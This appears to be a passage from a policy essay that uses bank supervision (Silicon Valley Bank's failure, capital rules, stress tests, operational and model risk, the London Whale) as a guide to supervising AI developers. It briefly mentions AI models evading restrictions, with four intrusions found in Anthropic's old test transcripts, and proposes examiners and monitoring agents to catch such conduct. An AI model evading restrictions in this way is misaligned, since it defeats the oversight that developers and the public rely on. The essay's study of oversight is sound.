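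AI developers have no comparable record. No catastrophe has happened yet, so nobcan fit a model to predict one or work out how often its alarms would be false. The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose six developers each operated for five years without one, for a total of 30 company-years. A yearly risk of 9.5% per company would still produce that result one time in 20. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for safety, because it assumes that the risk stays the same as the models become more capable.

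AI developers do have smaller incidents, such as the intrusions of 2026, and an agency could collect these and look for warning signs. That would help with disasters that start the same way, but would be of little use for others.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mostly from technology companies and their investors. Its parent group's assets tripled in two years, from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021, and the bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, SVB had a loss of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, nearly as much as its capital of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let it leave this loss out of its capital. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and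 California's bank regulator closed SVB the next day. American Banker's *Banks most at risk of failing share these three red flags* noted that SVB was one of three banks to collapse that spring after huge runs, and that these were three of the four largest bank failures in US history.

In April 2023 the Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own work, which showed that its examiners had found many problems at the bank. In November 2021 they issued six findings about how SVB managed its liquidity, including faults in its tests of whether it could survive a loss of funding. In May 2022 they criticized SVB's board, risk management and internal auditors. That summer they lowered its management rating to 3. When SVB failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

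Yet SVB's overall CAMELS rating was still 2, or "satisfactory". Examiners had also rated its handling of interest-rate risk satisfactory, and were planning to lower that rating when the bank failed.

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the review. He first blamed SVB's managers and board, but he also gave reasons for his agency's delay. SVB had grown so fast that it moved to a new supervisory team, which needed time to assess it. Staff said they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Congress had also relaxed the rules for banks of SVB's size in 2018, and the Federal Reserve then loosened its own requirements.

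Supporters of the narrower examination standard adopted in 2025 and 2026 argue instead that examiners wrote too many findings about procedures and gave too little weight to a basic financial risk visible in SVB's published accounts.

Some evidence supports Barr's view. *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) found that, among 91 banking groups studied between 2015 and early 2020, large ones took more risk after the 2018 law relieved them of some requirements. But the study concerns rules, so it cannot show whether examiners also became more timid. The critics are right that SVB's examiners misjudged its most important risk. The findings about liquidity and management still mattered, because a bank with better managers and a realistic plan for a run would have been more likely to survive. The two explanations are compatible, because examiners who must gather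 more evidence before acting have less time to work out which problem is urgent.

SVB was unusual. Banks rated 1 or 2 almost never fail within three years, and most failing banks decline slowly enough for examiners to downgrade them first. But SVB resembled an AI developer in how quickly it grew and its position changed, so it may be a better guide to AI supervision than the typical failed bank.

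### Capture, forbearance and cost

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. This can happen through the design of an agency as well as the conduct of its staff. After the Depression, the savings and loan (S&L) industry's trade association argued that examiners with too much discretion had caused unnecessary failures. As Kandrac and Schlusche recount in an earlier draft of their paper, its lobbying led the government to separate examination from supervision. For decades, the examiners who reviewed an S&L's books could not question the value of its loans or ask for corrections.

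There is less evidence of personal corruption. In 2012 Agarwal and colleagues thought that capture by the industry might explain some of the differences between lenient and strict states. By 2013 they had found no support for corruption, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them. State examiners seemed more lenient because they cared more about the local economy and their agencies had fewer staff and less money. SVB's chief executive sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco until his bank failed, which looked bad, but directors of these regional banks have no part in supervising individual banks.

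Forbearance means letting a weak bank stay open in the hope that it recovers. An examiner may do this for good reasons, but it can be dangerous, because the owners of an insolvent bank have nothing left to lose and so have a reason to gamble. The clearest example is the S&Ls that stayed open too long in the 1980s. Forbearance can sometimes be sensible, though. In the crisis after 2008, stricter supervision reduced lending of every kind, including business loans with low default rates. Correia and colleagues accept that some temporary forbearance may be justified to keep banks lending.

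The direct costs of supervision are easier to see. The Federal Reserve employs more than 2,300 examiners, the OCC employs its own, and banks must pay staff to deal with them. The large banks that benefited from the 2018 law had lower compliance costs and higher profits afterwards. They also took more risk, which may explain some of the increase in profits. The studies do not add up all the costs and benefits, so they cannot show whether the United States has the right number of examiners.

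### Which findings could hold for AI developers

The S&L result is the most likely to apply to AI developers. Like a bank's owners, an AI developer's owners can profit from risks that fall largely on outsiders, so an unsupervised developer will be tempted to take more of them, as the S&Ls were. The temptation may be weaker if managers fear what they are building, but they still face pressure from rivals and investors.

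Examiners also make banks report their condition more honestly, and could do the same for AI developers. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its reported capital downwards and a 3% chance of revising it upwards. Anthropic discovered its four intrusions only when it searched its old test transcripts. A public examiner could require every developer to make such searches and check the results. Examinations would work best for facts a company can look up, such as how often its models evaded a restriction, and less well for judgements about what a future model might do.

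An agency could copy the alternating examinations by sending two teams to the same developer, asking each for a rating, and comparing the two. Large differences would show that the ratings depended too much on who gave them. This would be affordable with only a handful of developers, and it would not require a record of past disasters.

Other findings depend on there being many similar banks. Hirtle and colleagues could match most of the banks that got extra attention with a similar bank elsewhere that didn't, but Google and Anthropic have no close equivalents that get less attention from supervisors. An AI agency would therefore find it hard to prove statistically that its work reduced risk. It would have to rely on less direct evidence, such as whether developers fixed the faults it found and whether its warnings about particular models were correct.

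The pressure to be lenient could also be greater than in banking. State examiners went easier on banks that mattered to the local economy. A national AI agency would supervise a few companies that much of the stock market depends on and that the government may regard as essential to competing with China. Paying staff enough to keep them from leaving for the industry would not remove that pressure.

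Finally, AI supervisors would have less time. After the office move in 1983, S&L supervisors took more than two years to regain control but still halted the growth in risky investments. An AI developer could train and release several new models in two years, and supervisors could not recall a model whose weights had already leaked.

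## How bank capital requirements work

Examiners can misjudge a bank or act too late, as they did at SVB. The law therefore also requires every US bank to have a minimum amount of capital, whatever its examiners think of it. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. It also gives the owners something to lose, so they have more reason to refuse a reckless gamble. And because capital usually shrinks before it runs out, supervisors can treat a falling capital ratio as a signal to intervene while the bank can still pay everyone.

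### Capital is funding, not a store of cash

Capital is one of the ways a bank pays for what it owns, including the cash in its vault. People often describe capital as money that a bank sets aside, even though a bank can lend out every dollar its shareholders give it. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), for example, uses the phrase "capital banks must have on hand". *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (Barr, 2026), by the Federal Reserve governor who led the SVB review, has a better phrase: banks "fund themselves with capital".

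Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, funded by $6.5 billion from shareholders and the rest from depositors and other lenders. If its capital requirement rises by $1 billion, it can sell $1 billion of new shares, repay $1 billion of debt, and keep every loan it has made. The higher requirement doesn't force the bank to leave any money idle, but it can still reduce lending because some banks would rather shrink than sell shares.

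### One bank, two ratios

Regulators compare a bank's capital with its assets in two ways. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-based ratio divides capital by risk-weighted assets, which are calculated by multiplying each asset by a factor for its riskiness and adding up the results. The table shows both ratios for the same bank before and after it loses $2 billion on company loans.

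| $ billion | Risk weight | Assets before | Weighted | Assets after | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries | 0% | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Mortgages | 50% | 30 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Company loans | 100% | 50 | 50 | 48 | 48 |
| Total | | 100 | 65 | 98 | 63 |
| Capital | | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Capital as a share of the total | | 6.5% | 10% | 4.6% | 7.1% |

A loss of 2% of the bank's assets has destroyed almost a third of its capital. The bank could return to a risk-based ratio of 10% by selling $1.8 billion of new shares. Alternatively, it could sell $18 billion of company loans at full value and buy Treasuries, which would cut its risk-weighted assets to $45 billion. The leverage ratio would then stay at 4.6%, because neither the bank's total assets nor its capital would change. If many banks replaced loans with Treasuries in a recession, companies would struggle to borrow.

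### Minimums, buffers and surcharges

The rules define several grades of capital. The strictest measure, common equity tier 1 (CET1), is essentially shareholders' money and retained profits. The Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) gives the minimums below and the combined ratios of the 32 large banks tested this year.

| Ratio | Capital counted | Divided by | Minimum | Large banks, end of 2025 |
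|---|---|---|---|---|
| CET1 | Common equity | Risk-weighted assets | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| Tier 1 | CET1 and some preferred shares | Risk-weighted assets | 6% | 14.2% |
| Total | Tier 1, some long-term debt and loan-loss reserves | Risk-weighted assets | 8% | 16.2% |
| Tier 1 leverage | Tier 1 | Total assets | 4% | 7.6% |
| Supplementary leverage (bigger banks only) | Tier 1 | Total assets and commitments such as unused credit lines | 3% | 6.3% |

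Large banks also need a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5% of risk-weighted assets on top of the CET1 minimum. A bank that dips into its buffer faces automatic limits on bonuses and payments to shareholders (Federal Reserve, 2025), which take effect without an examiner having to object first.

Eight banking groups must hold extra capital, called a surcharge, because their failure could damage the whole financial system. The Federal Reserve scores them on factors such as size, complexity, links to other firms and reliance on short-term borrowing from financial markets. Unlike the rest of the capital requirement, which depends on what the bank itself might lose, the surcharge depends on the harm its failure could do to others.

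### The stress test

Each year the Federal Reserve projects how large banks would fare in a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 version, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall 30% and share prices fall 58%. The 32 banks tested lose nearly $708 billion between them, but they keep earning income, so their combined CET1 ratio falls only from 12.8% to 11.2%.

The buffer equals the projected fall in a bank's own capital ratio plus a year of dividends, or 2.5% if that is higher. Suppose the example bank's ratio would fall by 2.8 percentage points and its dividends come to 0.6% of risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is then 3.4%, which brings its total requirement to 7.9% when added to the 4.5% minimum. The bank met this requirement at 10%, but at 7.1% it would have to restrict dividends and bonuses, even though it would still be above the minimum.

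The 2026 stress test results did not change any bank's buffer, because the Federal Reserve had frozen the buffers until 2027 while it took comments on its models. On 30 September it voted 6–1 to change the test, according to American Banker's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). It will invite public comment on the scenarios every year, and from 2028 it will average each bank's two latest results. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the Federal Reserve expects this to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level.

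Banks had sued for more openness about the stress test, with some justification, since they can't correct mistakes in a model they can't see. But a bank that knows how the test works can arrange its assets to do well on it. Barr (2025) opposed the disclosure plan partly because of this "potential for gaming". Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, would stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

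Averaging can work against banks. *DFAST averaging reform would hit 75% of tested banks* calculates that it would have increased projected capital losses for 16 of the 22 banks tested in both 2025 and 2026, because the 2026 test was milder for them. When results worsen, averaging would have the opposite effect, and requirements would rise more slowly than the danger.

A more serious weakness is that the test mostly leaves out the value banks' bonds have already lost because of high interest rates, even though rising rates got SVB into trouble. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) points out that rates fall in the Federal Reserve's hypothetical recessions. High rates going into the test also increase banks' projected income.

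### Where risk weights come from

Regulators originally set risk weights as round numbers for broad classes of assets, based on past losses and negotiations in the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. The standard US weight for a company loan is still 100%, whether the borrower is Microsoft or a struggling restaurant chain. A bank can therefore charge the weaker company a higher interest rate without needing more capital.

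Regulators tried to make the weights more precise by using credit ratings, and banks exploited those too. Before 2008 an ordinary US mortgage had a weight of 50%, so at a total capital requirement of 8% a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 it lent. A top-rated security made from mortgages had a weight of 20%, so a bank needed only $1.60 for every $100 it held. This gave banks a reason to turn mortgages into securities and hold the top-rated ones, many of which later proved much riskier than their ratings implied. In 2010 Congress told regulators to stop relying on ratings.

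The largest banks could also use their own models. For each loan, a bank estimated the chance of default within a year and the share of the loan it would then lose. A formula from the Basel Committee converted these estimates into the capital needed to survive a year so bad it should come only once in 1,000 years. For a company loan with two and a half years to run, a 1% chance of default and a 40% loss if it defaults, the formula raises the default rate to about 14% for such a year and produces a risk weight of about 82%. If the bank instead estimates the chance of default at 0.5%, the weight falls to about 62%.

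Applying that change to all the company loans in the example would raise the bank's risk-based ratio from 11.6% to 14.1%, with the same loans and $6.5 billion of capital. The bank might believe the lower estimate, and an examiner would need many years of data to prove it wrong for loans that rarely default. American banks that use these models must also calculate their ratios with the standard weights and obey the stricter result, which limits what they can gain from lower estimates.

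The surcharge partly depends on year-end figures, which gives banks an incentive to shrink some activities in December and expand them again in January. In a Federal Reserve staff memo, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026) recommend weakening this incentive by using yearly averages of daily or monthly figures for several indicators.

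### Why regulators kept a cruder ratio

Risk weights are least useful when an asset that everyone considers safe turns out to be risky. A bank that held only Treasuries would have no risk-weighted assets, so the risk-based ratio alone would require no capital, even though long-term Treasuries lose value when interest rates rise. European rules let banks give Greek government bonds a risk weight of zero, but in 2012 private holders lost more than half of the bonds' face value.

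The leverage ratio protects against such mistakes because it ignores risk weights. In the example above, the bank's leverage ratio would stay at 6.5% however its model changed. But a bank limited mainly by the leverage ratio needs as much capital for a Treasury as for a risky loan, so it has a reason to prefer the loan, which pays more. Regulators therefore want the leverage ratio to act as a backstop, with the risk-based ratio normally stricter.

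Regulators used that argument to loosen the leverage rule in November 2025. Until then, the eight largest groups needed a supplementary leverage ratio of 5%, and their insured banks needed 6%. According to FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements*, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve had said that regulators set these levels using forecasts of banks' safe assets that were now far out of date. The new rule, which took full effect in April 2026, requires 3% plus half of the surcharge a group would face under the international formula, capped at 4% for the insured banks. If that surcharge were 2%, the group would need 4%. One of these groups with the example bank's 4.6% after its loss would have broken the old standard but would meet the new one.

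*Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (Barr, 2025) objects that the rule cut capital requirements at the insured banks by $219 billion. The parent companies' own requirements prevent most of that capital from going to shareholders, but it can move from the insured banks to riskier parts of the group. *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function* (Campbell, 2026) reports Bowman's claim that banks are using the extra room to hold more Treasuries. That was the intended effect, but it is too early to know whether the Treasury market will hold up better in a crisis.

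### The 2026 package

In March 2026 the agencies proposed a wider revision, including the last parts of Basel III, the international agreement that followed the 2008 crisis. The revision was not yet final in early December, when Bowman told Congress she expected the Federal Reserve to finish it that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

The largest banks would stop using their own models for loans and calculate one set of risk-based ratios instead of two. They would also face an explicit capital charge for operational risk. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), for most other banks the risk weight on company loans would fall from 100% to 95%, and mortgage weights would depend on the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Risk weights also influence which loans banks make. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules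 will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, expects the revised rules to draw banks back into mortgage lending, which they had largely left to other lenders.

Under the US proposal, banks could still use their own models for trading risk. The Basel agreement limits how far such models can reduce a bank's requirement by setting a floor based on the standard method. The US proposal has no such floor, and Barr notes that it would instead use the standard method as a ceiling for trading risk. According to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026), the proposal is stricter than the international standard in some places and looser in others.

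For the largest banks, the Basel changes alone would raise CET1 requirements by 1.4%. The version proposed in 2023 would have raised them by 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Lower surcharges would reduce requirements by 3.8%, and changes to the stress test would reduce them by 2.4%. Together, the three changes would cut requirements by 4.8%, which is roughly like lowering a requirement of 10% of risk-weighted assets to 9.5%. Banks with under $100 billion in assets would get a larger cut of 7.8%.

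### How much capital is enough?

Supporters of the cuts point out that large banks have more than doubled their capital since 2008, adding over $1 trillion. Aiken and colleagues argue that some requirements are now excessive for ordinary lending and may have pushed it towards less regulated firms. They also say the surcharge has risen faster than the risk, partly because nobody adjusted its formula for inflation and economic growth.

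The Federal Reserve meant short-term market borrowing to make up 20% of a bank's surcharge score, but it has made up about 30%. The staff would reduce that share to 20%. Barr replies that if banks rely on this unstable funding more than expected, the problem is bigger than the Federal Reserve thought and the higher scores are right.

The cost of extra capital is also disputed. Suppose shareholders expect 10% a year and lenders accept 4%. Replacing $1 billion of debt with shares would cost the example bank $60 million a year, or 0.06% of its assets. The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argue that this overstates the cost to society. Shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return, they say, and debt is cheap partly because of tax breaks and public guarantees. They propose that shareholders provide 20% to 30% of a bank's total funding, several times what the rules require.

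*Deregulating in a Financial Boom* (Barr, 2026) cites International Monetary Fund research which found that capital of 15% to 23% of risk-weighted assets would have absorbed the losses in most past banking crises in rich countries. The large US banks are below that range on the narrowest measure of capital (12.8%) and within it on the broadest (16.2%). Barr also says most studies find that slightly too much capital reduces growth only a little, while slightly too little can sharply raise the risk of a crisis.

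That asymmetry is a better argument against the cuts than any single estimate, because the estimates vary too widely to show whether a 4.8% reduction is a mistake. But capital may do more to limit the damage from a crisis than to prevent one. Barr cites a study by Òscar Jordà and colleagues for its finding that countries with better-capitalised banks recovered faster, but the same study found almost no link between how much capital banks held and whether a crisis happened.

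### What the method presupposes

Even critics of the present rules accept the basic method, which works because of several features of banking that other industries may lack. The most basic is that a bank's losses and its capital are both sums of money, so a dollar of capital can cover a dollar of unpaid loans. A capital ratio cannot account for harm that nobody can price.

Risk weights also require a long record of losses. Banks have made mortgages and company loans through many recessions, so regulators can compare the two. Even so, regulators have to estimate company loan losses in the worst year out of 1,000 by extrapolating from only a few decades of data.

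Risk weighting also works only if it makes sense to add the assets together. Fifty loans of $1 billion to different companies have the same total weight as one loan of $50 billion, although a default on the large loan could destroy the bank. Regulators therefore have to set separate limits on lending to any one borrower.

Capital is the small difference between two large numbers, a bank's assets and its liabilities, so capital requirements depend on accurate, audited accounts. If the example bank overvalues its assets by 2%, almost a third of its capital does not exist. Accounts that follow the rules can still mislead. The 2026 package would make banks of SVB's size count losses on bonds they might sell, but not on bonds they plan to keep, where SVB had its largest loss.

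A capital requirement's effect on owners depends on how large the company's losses could be and whether the company bears the harm it causes. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so a larger stake makes them bear more of a large loss. If the worst possible loss is $10 billion, raising capital from $6.5 billion to $10 billion makes the owners bear all of it. If the worst possible loss is $1 trillion, the same increase raises their share from 0.65% to 1%, which would hardly change how they behave. Harm that costs the company nothing does not put their stake at risk.

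## How banks and supervisors measure operational and model risk

Capital requirements suit loans better than they suit operational risk. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. Examples include a clerk sending a payment to the wrong account, a trader hiding losses, and a hacker breaking into the payments system. Operational risk overlaps with model risk, the risk of harm from relying on a quantitative model that is wrong or used incorrectly.

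Operational and model risk are the banking risks most like those of AI. The worst losses are rare, people or software usually cause them, and no item on the balance sheet limits their size. By contrast, a bank that lends a company $10 million can lose about $10 million. Nick Leeson, a trader at the British bank Barings, had lost £827 million in unauthorized trades by early 1995. That was more than all the bank's capital, and nobody could have calculated the loss in advance from Barings' accounts.

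The Basel Committee's list of operational losses includes hacking damage, product defects and model errors, but a bank records only its own losses from these, such as settlements or repair costs. If hackers steal customers' data and the customers bear the whole loss, the bank records nothing. An AI developer that measured its risk this way would leave out any harm to outsiders that it did not have to pay for.

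### The advanced approach

Under Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, large banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed for operational risk. Regulators called this the advanced measurement approach. A typical bank sorted its past losses by cause and line of business. For each group, it estimated how many losses to expect in a year and how their sizes varied. It then simulated a year by drawing a number of losses, drawing a size for each, and adding them up. The bank repeated this perhaps a million times. Its capital had to cover the 99.9th percentile of the simulated annual losses, the amount that only one year in 1,000 would exceed.

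Frequent small losses, such as card fraud, are easy to estimate in this way. But the capital figure depends mostly on rare, very large losses, and five years of records have only a 0.5% chance of including a year with losses that large. The bank therefore had to fit a curve to its recorded losses and extend the curve to larger ones.

Suppose a bank has ten losses a year of more than €1 million, and the chance that any one of them exceeds €x million is x^(−1/ξ), where ξ (xi) describes how extreme the largest losses are. The bank would have 10,000 of these losses in 1,000 years. When losses vary this much, a single loss usually accounts for most of the total in the very worst years. The capital requirement is therefore roughly the size that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds, which is 10,000^ξ million euros.

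| ξ | Approximate capital requirement |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | €250 million |
| 0.7 | €630 million |
| 0.8 | €1.6 billion |
| 0.9 | €4 billion |
| 1.0 | €10 billion |

After five years the bank has 50 losses from which to estimate ξ. If its best estimate is 0.8, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.58 to 1.02, so the right requirement could be anywhere from about €200 million to €12 billion. Suppose the bank then suffers another loss of €100 million. Under its own model, a loss at least that large occurs about once every 30 years, so this one is not extraordinary. But it raises the estimate of ξ to 0.87 and doubles the requirement to about €3.2 billion.

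The bank would need about 43 years of losses to estimate the figure to within a factor of two. By then it would have replaced most of its staff and software, so its oldest losses would be a poor guide to the present. The 43-year estimate also assumes that the curve has the right shape. Several curves may fit 50 losses about equally well and still differ by billions of euros at the 99.9th percentile, which lets a bank choose the one that requires the least capital.

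In 2016, the Basel Committee proposed abolishing the use of internal models for operational risk. It said that the models were complex and that banks built them so differently that nobody could properly compare the results. The Committee's current standard, in force since January 2023, no longer allows these models.

### The replacement formula

The new standard starts from a bank's accounts. A "business indicator" combines measures of the bank's interest, fees and trading results, averaged over three years. Regulators take 12% of the first €1 billion of this indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion, and 18% of anything above that. The result is the business indicator component (BIC). They then multiply it by an internal loss multiplier:

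multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, and LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years.

For a bank with a business indicator of €2 billion, the business indicator component (BIC) is €120 million plus €150 million, or €270 million. If the bank has lost €18 million a year, the loss component (LC) is also €270 million. The ratio of LC to BIC is then 1, the multiplier is ln(e) = 1, and the bank needs €270 million of capital. If its losses double, the ratio is 2, the multiplier rises to about 1.24, and the requirement rises to €335 million.

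| Average annual losses (€ million) | LC (€ million) | Multiplier | Capital (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 146 |
| 9 | 135 | 0.83 | 224 |
| 18 | 270 | 1.00 | 270 |
| 36 | 540 | 1.24 | 335 |
| 180 | 2,700 | 2.08 | 562 |

A bank with no losses in ten years must still hold €146 million of capital, and one with ten times the usual losses needs only about twice the usual capital. A one-off loss of €180 million also has a modest effect. It raises the ten-year average by €18 million, which adds €65 million to the requirement. After ten years the loss drops out of the average and the requirement falls, whether or not the bank has fixed the cause.

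*Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, by Peters, Shevchenko and Hassani (2016), criticized an early draft of the formula as unstable and insensitive to risk. It recommended keeping internal models but standardizing how banks build them. It also objected that a merged bank could need more capital than the separate banks had needed in total. This is still true of the final version. Two banks with business indicators of €1 billion each need €120 million of capital apiece, or €240 million in total, but if they merged they would need €270 million, assuming a multiplier of 1. A regulator might reply that a larger bank is harder to control.

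Risk specialists at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse complained in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016) that the draft did not link a bank's required capital to its managers' actions. The final formula links the two, but slowly. Spending on staff and IT does not enter the business indicator, so a bank that doubles its security team gets no reduction in required capital until its recorded losses fall.

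The critics are probably right that the formula measures risk poorly. Nobody knows whether €270 million would cover this bank's losses in its worst year in 1,000. Regulators settled for the formula because they could enforce it. The bank cannot reduce the figure by choosing a different curve, and a supervisor with its accounts and loss records can check the calculation in minutes.

A country may even exclude past losses from the calculation by setting the multiplier to 1 for every bank, so that the charge depends only on the business indicator. According to ORX, an association of financial firms that share data on operational losses, Canada counts past losses and Australia does not.

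In 2026, US rules still included internal models for operational risk, but the capital package proposed in March would remove them. The new approach would apply to the largest banks, which regulators call Category I and II firms, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). Other banks could choose to adopt it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). The OCC (2026) describes the new operational risk charge as standardized and based on a bank's volume of business. If the final rule uses business volume alone, a bank's past losses will not affect its charge.

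### Managing a model nobody can fully trust

A bank also needs to know how far it can rely on its own models. Regulators have mostly told banks how to build, check and restrict these models rather than trying to put a number on their reliability. The main American text for 15 years was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. It traces model risk to errors in the model itself and to people using a sound model for something it was not designed to do.

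For example, a bank that uses a model to predict which mortgage borrowers will default records the model's purpose, owner and known weaknesses in an inventory. People who did not build the model then validate it by examining its theory and data, running it on loans that its developers did not use, and comparing its predictions with whether borrowers defaulted. They may approve it for ordinary mortgages but forbid its use for holiday homes because the data included too few of them. After that, staff keep comparing predictions with results, since a model built in good years may fail in a recession.

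The two agencies called the guiding principle "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who can get the model changed. Challengers need a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them, and enough influence to make others act. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the trading desk lacks the reason to look, and a junior analyst whom managers ignore lacks the influence. The agencies also warned against relying on a model's users to find its faults, because people seldom question a result that suits them.

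Checking predictions against results works well for a model that makes many predictions. Banks often measure trading risk by value at risk (VaR). A 95% daily VaR of $50 million means the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on only 5% of trading days, or about 12 days a year. If it loses more than that on 40 days in a year, the model is clearly wrong. Nobody could run the same test on the advanced approach's capital figure, which a bank's losses should exceed only once in 1,000 years.

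### The London Whale

A VaR model misled staff at JPMorgan Chase even though they could have tested it. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested spare deposits. By 2012, its London traders also held a very large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Rivals called one trader the London Whale because of the size of his positions.

In January 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit. At the end of the month it switched to a new model, which cut its reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million and brought it back under the limit. The traders kept enlarging the portfolio, which eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

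JPMorgan's own inquiry found that staff had to run the new model by copying figures by hand from one spreadsheet to another. To measure how much a rate had moved, one formula mistakenly divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 4.8% (10 divided by 210) instead of 9.5% (10 divided by 105). The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were. The bank's reviewers had approved the model after little testing against past results, and nobody made sure that the office completed the improvements the reviewers had requested.

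Lecture slides by Osterrieder describe the episode as traders modifying the model to reduce reported risk. The bank's inquiry attributed it to an ordinary mistake that a hurried review missed. In both accounts, the people best placed to notice the fault benefited from it. A spreadsheet error that doubled the office's VaR would probably have drawn complaints within days.

The faulty model did not choose the trades, and the bank had other warnings. A Senate investigation found that the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Traders and managers who ignored those breaches might have ignored an accurate VaR too. The investigation also found that the bank had told the OCC the new model would sharply reduce VaR, and that examiners did not follow up.

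SR 11-7 was about nine months old when JPMorgan adopted the model, and it already described most of what went wrong. The case therefore suggests that written principles achieve little when reviewers have no power to stop a model going into use, rather than that banks need better principles.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2026 the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance still covers model inventories, validation, monitoring and effective challenge, but it is shorter and gives banks more discretion.

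| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns data into estimates | A complex one, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Harm considered | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Main audience | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
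| Who should validate | People separate from the developers | Depends on the quality of the review more than on the organization chart |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies also now say they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, provided it pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as tighter limits on use.

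Shannon Kelly, a former senior regulator who now advises on AI and model risk, welcomes the change in *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*. Kelly thinks that many banks had been running standard batteries of tests to satisfy examiners, and that under the new guidance they have to work out when a model can be expected to perform well. Banks that take model risk seriously may do this. But validators' influence within a bank came partly from examiners' backing, and a validator who objects to a profitable model can no longer warn that departing from the guidance will itself bring criticism.

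Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 deals properly with generative AI, which produces text, code or images, or with agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. SR 11-7 predates both. Its definition of a model would cover a language model that estimated a borrower's chance of default, but not one that wrote letters to customers, because a letter is not a quantitative estimate. For methods outside the definition, the agencies asked only for "a rigorous control process". SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to decide on controls using its own risk management. It still applies to other kinds of AI, so it covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an AI agent that can move money.

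The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change, said the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including these newer kinds. Kelly suggests extending existing practice to them. A bank could have a second AI agent challenge the first one's decisions and shut it off if necessary. This might catch many errors, but two agents built on the same model could make the same mistake. Both versions of the guidance warn banks about models that share assumptions or data.

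Most banks buy their AI from outside, and the seller may not disclose the training data or the method. SR 26-2 tells banks to validate purchased models anyway, by learning what they can about the design and by monitoring the results. Kelly thinks this is a heavy burden for many banks and proposes that a nonprofit certify AI systems after inspecting them under strict confidentiality agreements. Each bank would then test only its own use of the system. The certifier could do the hardest checks using information that banks may not have, but it would need the developers' cooperation or a legal right of access.

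### What examiners look for in a bank's AI

In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing AI in ordinary banking tasks such as lending decisions, payments and fraud detection. Following a recent executive order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for everything the government used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) prepared the framework with the help of AI, and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

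The framework has sixteen components, including data governance, cybersecurity and testing. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. The OCC suggests classifying each use by those consequences, by how much authority the bank has handed over, and by how closely people supervise it, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

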